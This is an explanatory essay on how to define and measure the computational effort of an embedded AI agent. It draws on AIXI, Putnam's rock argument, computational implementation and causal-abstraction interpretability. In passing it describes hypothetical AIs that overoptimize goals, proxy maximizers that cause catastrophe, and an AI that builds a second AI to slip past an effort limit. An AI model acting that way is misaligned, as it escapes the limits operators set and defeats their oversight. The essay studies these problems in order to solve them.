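# Defining and measuring the computation or effort of an embedded agent

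## Why measure how hard an agent is working

An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. It is made of the same stuff as its environment, the environment's own processes carry out its thinking, and no fixed boundary separates the two. People are embedded agents, and so is any AI system that runs on a chip. Such an agent needs time, power and hardware to decide what to do. Its effort is the amount of resources it uses to decide, regardless of how good the decision turns out to be. Computer scientists can state exactly what resources a program uses on a specified machine. Such measures are much harder to apply to an agent that is part of a larger world, and researchers have not agreed on which one to use.

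Much of the interest in measuring an agent's effort comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their operators intend. Suppose an operator asks a very capable AI to paint one car pink and wants it to stop once the car is painted. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, uses this request to introduce mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for ever more extreme ways to improve the result.

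Giving an AI a small goal does not by itself make its effort mild. Suppose an AI scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Extra pink cars add nothing to the score, but the AI can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. Painting a second car pink raises the probability slightly, and so does painting a millionth. If the designers instead tell the AI to accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance, a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also qualifies, and nothing in the rule makes the AI find a more modest plan first.

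So designers would like to limit how hard the system tries. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, lists this among eight open research areas. They wanted formal models of systems that "try as hard as necessary but no harder". The obvious tool is regularization, which in machine learning means adding a penalty for some unwanted property of the solution. But a penalty needs a quantity to act on, and they reported that it was unclear how to regularize against optimizing too hard because it was unclear how to measure optimization. Metrics existed for something like a system's capability to optimize, but as far as they knew, nobody had tried to use one to penalize excessive optimization.

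"Optimization" in that complaint could mean either how much work the system puts into its search or how far the result ends up from what would have happened anyway. The second is called optimization power and has its own literature. More work does not necessarily produce more optimization power. Davidmanheim (2019) points out in *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* that a long search time may only indicate an inefficient search.

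*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a formal case for restraint. Its agent pursues a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people actually want, which the designers convey in a limited number of bits. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable maximizer of the proxy causes a catastrophe. With enough constraint, the same agent can do better than the status quo, at least in a simplified finite setting. A parameter λ, interpreted as optimization pressure, sets the strength of the constraint. A mathematician can choose any value for λ, but an engineer needs a quantity that can be measured on real hardware, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

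Limiting an agent's effort does not guarantee a mild result, because an extreme plan may take little effort to find. Taylor and colleagues give the case of a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the goal. Limiting effort still seems useful, because further search is one way for a system to find unusual plans where a flawed goal differs from the intended one. Engineers already limit search informally when they cap the search depth of chess programs so that people can enjoy playing against them, or stop training a model early so that it doesn't fit its data too closely.

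### Steps, programs and machines

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that leads from an input to an answer, like the school method for long division. A program is an algorithm written in a form that a machine can execute. To reason about programs without depending on a particular kind of computer, theorists use the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in the 1930s. It has a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. It is always in one of a finite set of internal settings, called control states. For each combination of state and symbol, a lookup table gives what to write, which way to move the head and which state to enter next. The machine's running time is the number of steps it takes before it halts, and its memory is the number of cells it uses.

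A Turing machine that turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0 needs a table of three lines: on 0, write 1 and move right; on 1, write 0 and move right; on a blank, halt. Given 0110, it swaps four digits and then takes one last step on the blank, so it runs for 5 steps and uses 5 cells. For n digits it takes n + 1 steps. A second machine, whose cells each hold a pair of digits, handles 0110 in 3 steps. Turing showed that a universal machine can read a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitate it, though this usually takes extra steps.

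All of this assumes that someone has already specified the machine, where its input enters, and when the run begins and ends, but none of these is given for an agent embedded in the world.

### An agent outside its world, and one inside

The best-known theoretical model of an ideal agent avoids the difficulty by leaving the world altogether. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, takes actions a and receives observations o and rewards r, up to a final step m. At step k it chooses

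$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m)=o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal machine, and each q is a program for a possible environment. For a given sequence of observations and rewards, AIXI collects every program that would produce it in response to AIXI's actions. It weights each program by 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a program one bit shorter counts double. It then multiplies the total weight by the reward along that sequence. Finally, it works back from the last step to the present, taking the best action at each step and summing over everything it might observe.

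AIXI's formula has no term for the computation needed to evaluate it, which is more than any computer could finish. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes AIXI as a formal definition rather than an algorithm, since it is only limit-computable, meaning that a program can converge on the right action but can never confirm that it has reached it. Because the formula does not count this computation against the agent, an instruction to AIXI not to try so hard would not refer to anything in the model.

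Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person at a video game, who watches the screen, presses the buttons and has no reason to suppose that the game is simulating him. A real AI system would need to recognize that its computations obey the physics of the world it is acting on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, draw the same contrast with two characters. Alexei plays the video game and never has to think about the brain he is playing with. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. They list four marks of agents like Emmy, and each makes trouble for anyone who wants to meter her thinking:

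- She has no well-defined input and output channels, so there is no agreed point at which the counting starts or stops.
- She is smaller than her environment, which leaves plenty of room for computing outside her that may or may not be on her behalf.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself, so the program under measurement may change halfway through.
- She consists of parts similar to the rest of the world, and no special substance marks the thinking off from everything else that is going on.

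Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make this idea precise in *The World Is Bigger!*. Their environment is a universal computer, and an embedded agent is an automaton that the computer simulates in a finite part of its own state. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an unlimited grid of black and white cells in which one fixed rule updates every cell from its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in Life would be a pattern of cells. Every cell updates at every step, whether it is part of the agent or in empty space, so counting updates is trivial, but the count gives no information about the agent until someone decides which cells belong to it. Orseau and Ring had earlier gone further, treating the agent as just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a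 theory with so few assumptions is of much use.

### Five tests for a measure

Operations, seconds, program length and heat are all candidates for the missing quantity. The five tests below give a common basis for comparing them. They are not a standard list from the literature, but most of them address a difficulty that someone has already run into.

*Attribution* is the requirement that the measure count all of the agent's computing and nothing else. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives the common example of a language model running inside a controller program that writes its prompts, checks its answers and decides whether to try again. If the boundary is around the whole workflow, the controller's work counts, but if it is around the model alone, the prompts are input and the work of producing them is not counted. Neither boundary is wrong, but a measurement means little unless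 its user states which one applies.

A measure is *stable* if its value stays the same when the machine or encoding changes. Step count fails this test on a small scale, since the two digit-swapping machines above take 5 and 3 steps to do identical work. Some dependence on the machine is probably unavoidable, in which case it matters how large that dependence can get.

*Relevance* requires that a higher reading go with more optimization. Evidence from current AI agents suggests that this isn't automatic. Many language models now have an effort setting, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared the tasks that agents solved at neighbouring settings. Higher effort often solved more tasks overall, but it also failed some that lower effort had solved and used more resources than necessary on others that lower effort could already solve. (Chance variation between runs can account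 for some of the failures.) In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), a higher setting most clearly affected resource use. Performance improved on only some metrics, and when the same agent used more resources on a run, the result was not consistently better. Task scores are an imperfect proxy for optimization, so these results don't settle the matter, but they show that relevance should be checked rather than assumed.

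*Observability* is whether a quantity can be read off a real system. Even an exactly defined quantity can be impossible to obtain. Tokens, the word-pieces that a language model produces one at a time, are easy to observe because providers bill for them. Sunehag treats tokens and money as practical proxies whose relation to the underlying work depends on the implementation. While the test setup stays fixed, though, a convenient count may do nearly as well as a principled one. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which tested agents that search document collections, step counts and token-based measures had a rank correlation above 0.85, and swapping one for another changed the paper's score for effort calibration by less than 20%.

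The last requirement is *resistance*, which means that nothing should lower the measured effort except thinking less. This goes beyond attribution because it assumes the agent has a reason to lower the measurement. Arbital raises the case of an AI that builds a second AI to do the hard optimizing. The first AI may spend very little effort of its own, but the result is not mild. A measure can also count too much. Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, notes how hard it is to count delegated thinking toward an agent's effort without also counting all the thinking that humans will ever do.

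### A chess program on a faster chip

Chess engines are convenient for comparing measures of effort because they report how many positions they examine and how long they take. An engine looks ahead through possible continuations, evaluates the positions it reaches and plays the move that leads to the best of them. Suppose an engine examines 60 million positions before each move, at a million positions per second, so each move takes a minute. If it runs on a single thread and is moved to a chip that is twice as fast, it can examine the same number of positions and play the same move in 30 seconds. It would be odd to say that the engine is trying half as hard just because it takes half the time.

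If the owner instead lets the engine run for the full minute, it examines 120 million positions and plays better. The same version of Stockfish, a leading free engine, plays more strongly when it can search more positions per second, according to the *Syzygy tablebases* page of its documentation.

Improving an algorithm can change both the number of operations it performs and the time it takes. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the new engine examined about half as many positions per second as the old one. The claimed gain is on chess's rating scale, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64% against the weaker side. The chess site Lichess, which runs Stockfish on its users' games, had to recalibrate because 2.25 million positions with the network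 took as long on middle-aged processors as 4 million without it. Each position took about 1.8 times as long, so the change in "operations" depends on whether one counts positions or the machine instructions used to evaluate them. By the Stockfish project's own account, someone upgrading from version 14 to version 17 could analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality.

| Change | Seconds per move | Positions examined | Playing strength |
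|---|---|---|---|
| Chip twice as fast, same allowance of positions | half | same | same |
| Chip twice as fast, same time | same | double | higher |
| Neural network added, same time | same | about 44% fewer | higher |
| Stockfish 14 to 17, same quality of analysis | a sixth or less | not reported | roughly the same |

The third row matters most for the pink car. Suppose a designer had capped the number of positions the 2019 engine could search per move, to give a club player a fair chance. The same cap on the 2020 engine would allow more seconds of computing and make it a stronger opponent.

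## When a physical system counts as performing a computation

The positions a chess engine examines are easy to count because people designed the computer it runs on. They decided in advance which voltages stand for 0 and which for 1, so anyone who knows the design can translate the chip's physical states into the program's states. The rule for this translation is called a decoding map. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) contrasts such machines with brains, cells and insect colonies. Researchers often describe these as computing, but nobody designed them to compute or supplied a decoding map. A trained neural network falls between the two cases. Its engineers know which voltages encode its numbers, but often do not know what algorithm the network implements.

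To count an agent's steps, we first need to know what computation it is performing. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it performs. Philosophers disagree about what implementation requires, and some doubt that there is any fact of the matter.

### Putnam's rock

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed an early and influential account of when a physical system performs a computation, now known as the simple mapping account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives it two conditions. First, there must be a mapping from the system's physical states to the computation's states. Second, whenever the computation's rules lead from one state to another, a system in a physical state that maps to the first must go into a physical state that maps to the second.

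In 1988 Putnam himself showed how little this requires. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) quotes and reconstructs his argument, which uses finite-state automata, machines with a finite number of states and a table that gives each state's successor. In the example, the automaton has two states, A and B, each of which leads to the other, so a run of seven stages from A goes ABABABA. The physical system is a rock, observed from 12:00 to 12:07.

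1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam argues that radiation and gravity from natural clocks reach every ordinary object and keep altering its details.
2. Divide the seven minutes into seven intervals. Let s₁ be the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on. By step 1, these sets do not overlap.
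3. Define a as the condition of being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and b as the condition of being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
4. Map a to A and b to B. Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock goes through abababa, which translates into ABABABA.

Under the simple mapping account, the rock has run the automaton. The same method works for any object that never repeats a state and any automaton that takes no input. The method also doesn't fix the number of intervals, so someone who divides the same seven minutes into seven million intervals can say that the rock performed seven million steps.

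Putnam accepted that a rock without the right kind of inputs and outputs cannot implement an automaton that has them. But he argued that any system with the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton that would have produced them. Chalmers gives an example of two machines that each take a number as input. One always outputs zero. The other exhaustively checks whether the number is prime, outputting zero at each step and again at the end, whatever the result. The two look identical from outside, but the second does far more work. If Putnam is right, a device that behaves this way implements both machines, and no fact about the device determines how much work it is doing.

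John Searle reached a similar conclusion less formally. *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak, 2012) retells his example of a desktop computer running Microsoft Word in front of a brick wall. The wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all moving. Searle claims that so much activity almost certainly includes some pattern with the same structure as the computer's activity, so the wall is running Word too. A critic can reasonably ask Searle to produce the pattern, but Putnam's argument is harder to dismiss because it includes instructions for building the mapping.

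### Transitions that did not happen

Chalmers replies that Putnam matched only one run of the automaton. A computer's transitions are reliable, meaning that if it were in a given state, it would go into the next one however it had got there. The rock's transitions depend on everything that happened around it between 12:00 and 12:07. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state that belongs to neither a nor b. Putnam's mapping also assigns nothing to any states of the automaton that this run never reaches.

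Chalmers then shows how to get around his own objection. Suppose an object contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever happens nearby, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Suppose also that an automaton has four states, in which A and B lead to each other and so do C and D. Successive clock readings can stand for A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and for C, D, C, D and so on when it is at 2. Even if the dial stays at 1 throughout, the object would have gone from C to D if someone had set the dial to 2. By the same method, any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without input, provided the clock never runs out of new states. Most physical systems contain something that can serve as a dial, such as the marks on a rock.

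Chalmers attributes this result to the automata having no input. Such an automaton can only follow a fixed track from each starting state, and a clock can imitate any fixed track. So he turns to automata whose next state depends on both the current state and an input. A clock that ignores its inputs can't imitate these, but a system with an input memory can. An input memory is a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, like a notebook in which someone writes them down. Because the notebook never returns to an earlier state, a mapping can assign each of its pages to whatever state the automaton would be in by then. The machine that only ever outputs zero therefore implements the exhaustive primality tester once it has a notebook and a dial. Chalmers finds this quite counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this kind.

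His solution is to use combinatorial state automata, in which each state is a list of components, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. Each component must correspond to its own region of the physical system, and the system must make the correct transition from every combination of component states, including combinations that never occur. Because the correct next state of one component usually depends on what the others contain, a sham implementation with a notebook in every region would need each region to copy the full contents of all the regions at every step. With three components, each region's record would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length after 100 steps, so no physical system could keep this up for long.

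Chalmers admits that a definition is still missing something if it excludes such shams only because they would be too big. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details for later. He also worries that the rule about regions is too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves the same value from place to place.

Sprevak argues that the account needs more than repairs because it is not general enough, leaves key relations unclear and does not stop the triviality arguments. The philosopher Jack Copeland objects to how Putnam made his mapping. Putnam knew the automaton's run in advance and divided the rock's history to fit it, so whoever constructs the mapping has to work out the next state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a recent proposal by Anderson and Piccinini, which requires a physical state to be exactly as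 informative about the rest of the computation as the computational state it stands for. Suppose someone labels the rising temperatures of a rock in the morning sun 0, 1, 0, 1. The exact temperature shows how far the run has got, but a 0 or 1 alone does not, so the rock fails the requirement.

Two other families of accounts require more than the mapping. On semantic accounts, only states that represent something can be computational states. This counts minds and laptops as computing and excludes most rocks, but the mathematical theory of computation does not seem to need representation. Putnam's problem also returns if an observer can choose to read anything as representing anything. Mechanistic accounts require a system whose parts have the function of processing something according to rules. An advantage is that a broken calculator can count as having made a mistake, whereas on a purely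 causal account it has computed some other function.

Chalmers accepts that most systems implement several automata at once, some coarser and some finer. This does not undermine his theory of mind, because whether a system implements a given complex automaton is still an objective question. But a criterion that rules out rocks as computers does not settle how many steps a real computer has taken, because whoever counts the steps still has to choose one of the automata.

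### Computation hidden in the map

Wolpert and Korbel approach the matter as mathematicians and ask for the complete set of computations that a given system performs. They describe a physical system by a set of states X, a set of times T and a rule f, where f(t, t′, x) is the state at time t′ of a system that was in state x at time t. An abstract computation has the same form, with its own states Y and its own rule g. An encoding φ assigns to each computational state y a set φ(y) of physical states, and sets for different y must not overlap. The physical system emulates the computation if, for all times t and t′ in T and every y,

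$$f(t, t', \varphi(y)) \subseteq \varphi(g(t, t', y)).$$

The left side is the set of physical states reached by starting anywhere in φ(y) and letting physics run from t to t′. The right side is the set of states that encode the correct answer. Emulation requires the first set to lie inside the second. In practice, one can choose any physical state that encodes y, let the system evolve, and decode the result with φ⁻¹.

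For example, suppose a frictionless pendulum takes two seconds to swing out and back. If we divide its cycle into two halves, labelled 0 and 1, and let T be the whole seconds, every state in one half leads to a state in the other half one second later. The pendulum therefore emulates Putnam's two-state automaton at one step per second. If we instead divide the cycle into 60 equal stages and let T advance by a thirtieth of a second, each stage leads to the next, and the pendulum emulates a counter that takes 30 steps per second. Both maps meet the condition exactly, and neither is contrived.

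The example relies on the definition treating the computation's time as identical to physical time. Wolpert and Korbel note that the two could differ, though this would require more complicated notation. The number of steps would then be independent of the number of seconds.

Wolpert and Korbel also sketch a proof that many systems can be read as performing infinitely many computations. The proof uses a physical system that can emulate a universal Turing machine. Some of the system's physical states encode a pair (p, x), where p is the machine to imitate and x is that machine's input, and other states encode outputs. The system can be interpreted as one particular machine p′ by considering only the starting states that encode p′ with some input, and reading the outputs as before. This works for every p′, so the same system can be decoded as any Turing machine. The sketch matches only inputs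 and outputs, not the steps in between, though Wolpert and Korbel say that more work would extend the result to their step-by-step definition.

This conclusion is milder than Putnam's. A laptop unsurprisingly performs different computations when it starts with different programs in memory, but Putnam claimed that a single run of a single rock can be read as every computation at once. We have to restrict the maps to exclude such readings.

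The encoding or decoding may do the computing instead of the physical system. For example, a stone could be said to factorize numbers if a user carves a number's prime factors into it and later reads them off, but the factorization happens in the encoding, and the stone only stores the result. To rule out such cases, Wolpert and Korbel propose limiting the time or memory that a universal Turing machine would need to carry out the encoding and decoding. A typical limit is polynomial time, meaning that the running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Such a limit also has a practical basis, because a user has to be able to set up the system and read the result.

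Limiting the maps to polynomial time works well against the factorizing stone, since nobody knows a polynomial-time method for factorizing large numbers on an ordinary computer. But this limit is too loose for measuring effort. Sorting a list takes polynomial time, so a map within the limit could sort the list by itself and leave nothing for the physical system to do. Counting the actual number of steps would require a tighter limit, or including the work of the maps in the count. Wolpert and Korbel point out that the limit may also be too strict for a system whose own computation takes more than polynomial time. In that case, they suggest tying the power of the maps to the power of the computation.

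### Does every network implement every algorithm?

The same dispute has reappeared in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained neural networks follow. Researchers can stop a network halfway through a run, change one part of its state and observe the effect, which Putnam could not do with a rock. Causal abstraction, a framework many of them use, turns this into a test of implementation. Suppose the proposed algorithm has an intermediate variable. A researcher runs the network on one input, extracts the part of its internal state that supposedly holds the variable, and inserts it into a run on a different input. If the network implements the algorithm, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's output does when the variable is swapped in the same way. The proportion of swaps that produce the predicted result is called the interchange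 intervention accuracy.

Networks usually spread a variable over many artificial neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges a layer's numbers so that the variable sits in one place. This map serves as the decoding map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. Their theorem also requires that the inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can produce every output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit in order. They consider these conditions reasonable for modern networks, though the third may fail in theory.

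The theorem requires that the network already produce the right outputs, so it is close to Putnam's claim about automata with inputs and outputs. It also holds under the kind of test that ruled out the rock, because it covers what the network would do under swaps. For measuring effort, this means that a quick algorithm and a laborious one for the same task can both count as the network's algorithm, provided both fit.

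Sutter and colleagues then tested this on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a map, and Bob gave it to" with the right name. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a multi-layer neural network as the alignment map, intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained models with random parameters. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, and these models could not, so the experiment went beyond the theorem. The 410-million-parameter model began to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map achieved near-perfect intervention accuracy throughout training. Linear maps, which can only add up the network's internal values in fixed proportions,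 came close to perfect intervention accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

The obvious explanation is that the complex map learned to do much of the task itself, like the person carving factors into the stone. The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. That map depends on perfect knowledge of the network, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In a test on a small network, one of three algorithms stayed at around 50% accuracy even with a complex map, probably because the map lacked the capacity.

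Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and still define implementation as causal abstraction, always relative to a class of permitted maps. They agree that, under the theorem's conditions, every network implements every algorithm for its task if all maps are permitted. An experimenter can use even a very contrived map to identify which changes to the network will have the effects that the algorithm predicts, but a true claim about implementation may explain very little.

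Geiger and colleagues expect an explanation of a system to predict what it will do in untested situations. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain identical pictures or both contain different ones. If she does this by checking whether each pair is identical and then comparing the two answers, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. An algorithm matched to her brain activity through a contrived map would give no reason to expect this. They therefore prefer maps that pick out parts native to the way the system works, and they think the right restriction on maps probably varies between kinds of system. In a network trained on a version of this task, a rotation was enough to reveal the algorithm.

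Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can mislead. They start with an imaginary English language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. They then add a neuron that registers whether the subject is male or female but connects to nothing afterwards, so the model's behavior doesn't change. A linear map can still combine this idle neuron with the direction that controls singular and plural verbs. When a researcher makes swaps through that map, changing "man" to "woman" changes "is" to "are", and the model appears to follow a grammatical rule that doesn't exist.

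The researchers found the same thing in real models. In Pythia's one-billion-parameter model, a slightly extended rotation was enough to link the subject's gender to the verb's number. The more worrying case was two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where the proposed variable was the carried 1, which the model could plausibly compute. Rotations alone failed to find this variable, but the extended map found it, and swaps through that map changed the tens digit as predicted. Yet when the researchers deleted the two dimensions the map had identified, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model wasn't using those dimensions for addition, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

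Wolpert and Korbel's remedy would not have caught this error, because a linear map takes about as little computation as any map can. The map instead caused the error by connecting two things that are separate in the model. A researcher who trusted the swaps would have counted a carrying step that addition apparently did not need.

### What this means for counting steps

The number of steps in a computation always depends on the decoding map. For an AI system on a chip, the engineers' map lets us count floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers in the computer's standard format for fractions. That count is well defined, but it measures the arithmetic, not the algorithm that the trained network uses the arithmetic to carry out. Two researchers can agree on the number of FLOPs and still disagree about whether the network evaluated ten plans or none.

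Even the number of arithmetic operations the human brain performs is open to interpretation. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* compared several ways of estimating the brain's equivalent in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One method starts from the signals that pass between nerve cells, another scales up from artificial systems that do the job of a small part of the brain, and another uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit. The estimates span several orders of magnitude, depending on the method. Carlsmith was estimating how much computing power a machine would need to do what the brain does, which may differ from the number of operations the brain itself performs, if there is such a number.

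Round figures, chosen only for illustration, show how easily the gap arises even when the brain's activity is the same. Suppose a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions where nerve cells pass signals to one another, and each receives one signal per second. If every signal counts as one operation, the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. A more detailed model might need 100 operations to describe what a signal does at a synapse, which raises the total to 10¹⁶. If the model instead updates every synapse once per millisecond, whether or not a signal has arrived, the total is 10¹⁷ even at one operation per update.

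## Which computation belongs to the agent

Even if everyone accepts the engineers' decoding map, and so agrees on which operations are happening on which machines, we still have to decide which of those operations are the agent's before we can measure its effort.

Consider an AI agent that runs on a server and has to find the cheapest way to heat a house. It multiplies some figures with a calculator program on the same server and reads notes it stored last week. It queries a search engine, starts a copy of itself on a second server to look into heat pumps, and emails a heating engineer to ask whether the radiators are big enough. To compare the criteria, suppose the agent's own thinking takes 100 units of computing, the calculator 1, reading the notes 2, the search 5 and the copy 100. Writing the notes took another 300 last week. The engineer thinks for ten minutes, and there is no agreed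 way to convert that into units.

### The machine it runs on

The simplest criterion is to count all the computing inside a chosen physical device. For the first server, that gives 100 + 1 + 2 = 103 units. An operator can read this figure off the hardware, but it leaves out the copy, which runs the same program for the same purpose. If the agent had started the copy on the first server instead, the count would have been 203. The criterion can also count too much, since it would include another customer's job on the same server.

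It isn't always obvious where the device ends, either. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can be part of what the person acts and observes with, depending on the activity. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that even a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if the owner relies on it enough. If the AI's notes are part of the AI in this sense, the 300 units it took to write them were its own earlier thinking. Whether those units belong in today's total depends on when the count starts, and the same is true of the computation used to train the AI.

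### Boundaries that screen off

A boundary can also be defined by information instead of hardware. A Markov blanket of a group of variables I is a set of other variables B that screens I off from everything else, E. Once we know B, learning about E gives us no further information about I:

$$P(I, E \mid B) = P(I \mid B)\,P(E \mid B).$$

The traffic on the first server's network cable is roughly such a blanket. Someone who knew every message in and out would learn almost nothing more about the server by inspecting the search company's data centre. If we draw the boundary at the cable, the agent's total is again 103.

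But we could equally draw the boundary around both servers, or around both servers and the search engine. Lewandowski and colleagues, whose embedded agents are automata inside a universal computer, use a closely related idea that shows how common such boundaries are. A region's boundary-space is the set of cells outside it that we need to know, along with the region itself, to work out the region's next state. In the Game of Life, the boundary-space of a single cell is its 8 neighbours. Predicting the cell k steps ahead requires knowing the (2k + 1)² − 1 cells around it, which is 24 for two steps and 440 for ten. Every finite region has a boundary-space, even a patch of empty grid, so having one doesn't make a region an agent.

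Lewandowski and colleagues describe an agent with input cells X, output cells Y and internal cells Θ. One function determines the output from the input and the internal state, and another determines the next internal state. The grid's ordinary update rule carries out both functions, so the environment computes the agent. They prove that if the input cells are exactly the boundary-space of the internal cells for some number of steps, the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary agent that receives observations from a partly hidden environment and acts on it, so the usual division between agent and environment holds inside the grid.

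The number of internal cells limits what such an agent can do. With 20 black-or-white cells, for example, it has about a million possible internal states. But this limits only the agent's capacity, which it may leave unused. An agent can also get more computing done without adding internal cells, as the heating agent does when it starts a copy on another machine.

### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to find agents by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if those actions came to have different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The definition excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, since the rock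 would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. The mouse will start going left if an experimenter moves the cheese mostly to the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, and lets the mouse learn about the change.

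The experimenter can also find out the mouse's goal. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that the cheese was the goal and the mouse's position was only a means of getting it. An algorithm uses many such experiments to identify decisions and goals, and assigns decisions that serve the same goal to the same agent.

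This handles the copy better than the physical criterion does. The copy serves the same goal and would change its behavior if its actions had different effects, so the algorithm would treat the two programs as one agent with at least 200 units of computing. The calculator would return the same product whatever anyone did with it, so it is not an agent. The algorithm doesn't determine whether a tool's computing belongs to its user, so the calculator's 1 unit and the 2 units for reading the notes remain unassigned. The search engine also adapts if we include the company that keeps adjusting it, but the company would count as a separate agent because it has its own goals.

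Kenton and colleagues similarly count a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. They say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system by rewarding its successes, because the policy is fixed after training. The case is less clear for an AI that can read a message that its calculator is broken and change its plans.

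The criterion fails when the engineer shares the AI's goal. If she also wants only the cheapest heating for the house, the algorithm assigns her decisions to the same agent as the AI's, so her ten minutes of thought count as the AI's effort. They would not count if she wanted to sell radiators. Kenton and colleagues found this error in a model of a robot helping a human with a shared goal, which violates their assumption that separate agents have separate goals. They suggest that a condition on what each agent remembers might distinguish the human from the robot. Such a condition might also distinguish the AI from its copy once their memories differ.

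The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model leaves out a decision, the algorithm labels that decision's direct effects as decisions instead. For example, if the model leaves out the AI's choice of search query, the algorithm could label the search results as a decision.

### Choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that this kind of dependence is unavoidable. They hold that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, which consists of four commitments: where the agent's boundary lies, which causal variables to consider, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. They illustrate the choice of boundary with computer scientist Nan Jiang's example of a learning algorithm that processes its observations with a neural network. The boundary could enclose the whole network and its random number generator,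 or only the last few layers. Jiang showed that this choice can change important quantities, including the optimal policy.

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are one way to write down a choice of boundary. A frame consists of a set A of things the agent could do, a set E of things the environment could do, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair. Suppose the AI on the first server has 3 options and its copy has 4. If the agent includes only the first server, A has 3 members and the copy's behavior belongs to E. If the agent includes both servers, A has 12 members, one for each combination of options. The possible worlds are the same either way. A frame lists the agent's options but not the work of choosing between them. An AI that picks at random and one that deliberates for an hour can have the same frame, so a frame doesn't measure effort even after the boundary is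 settled.

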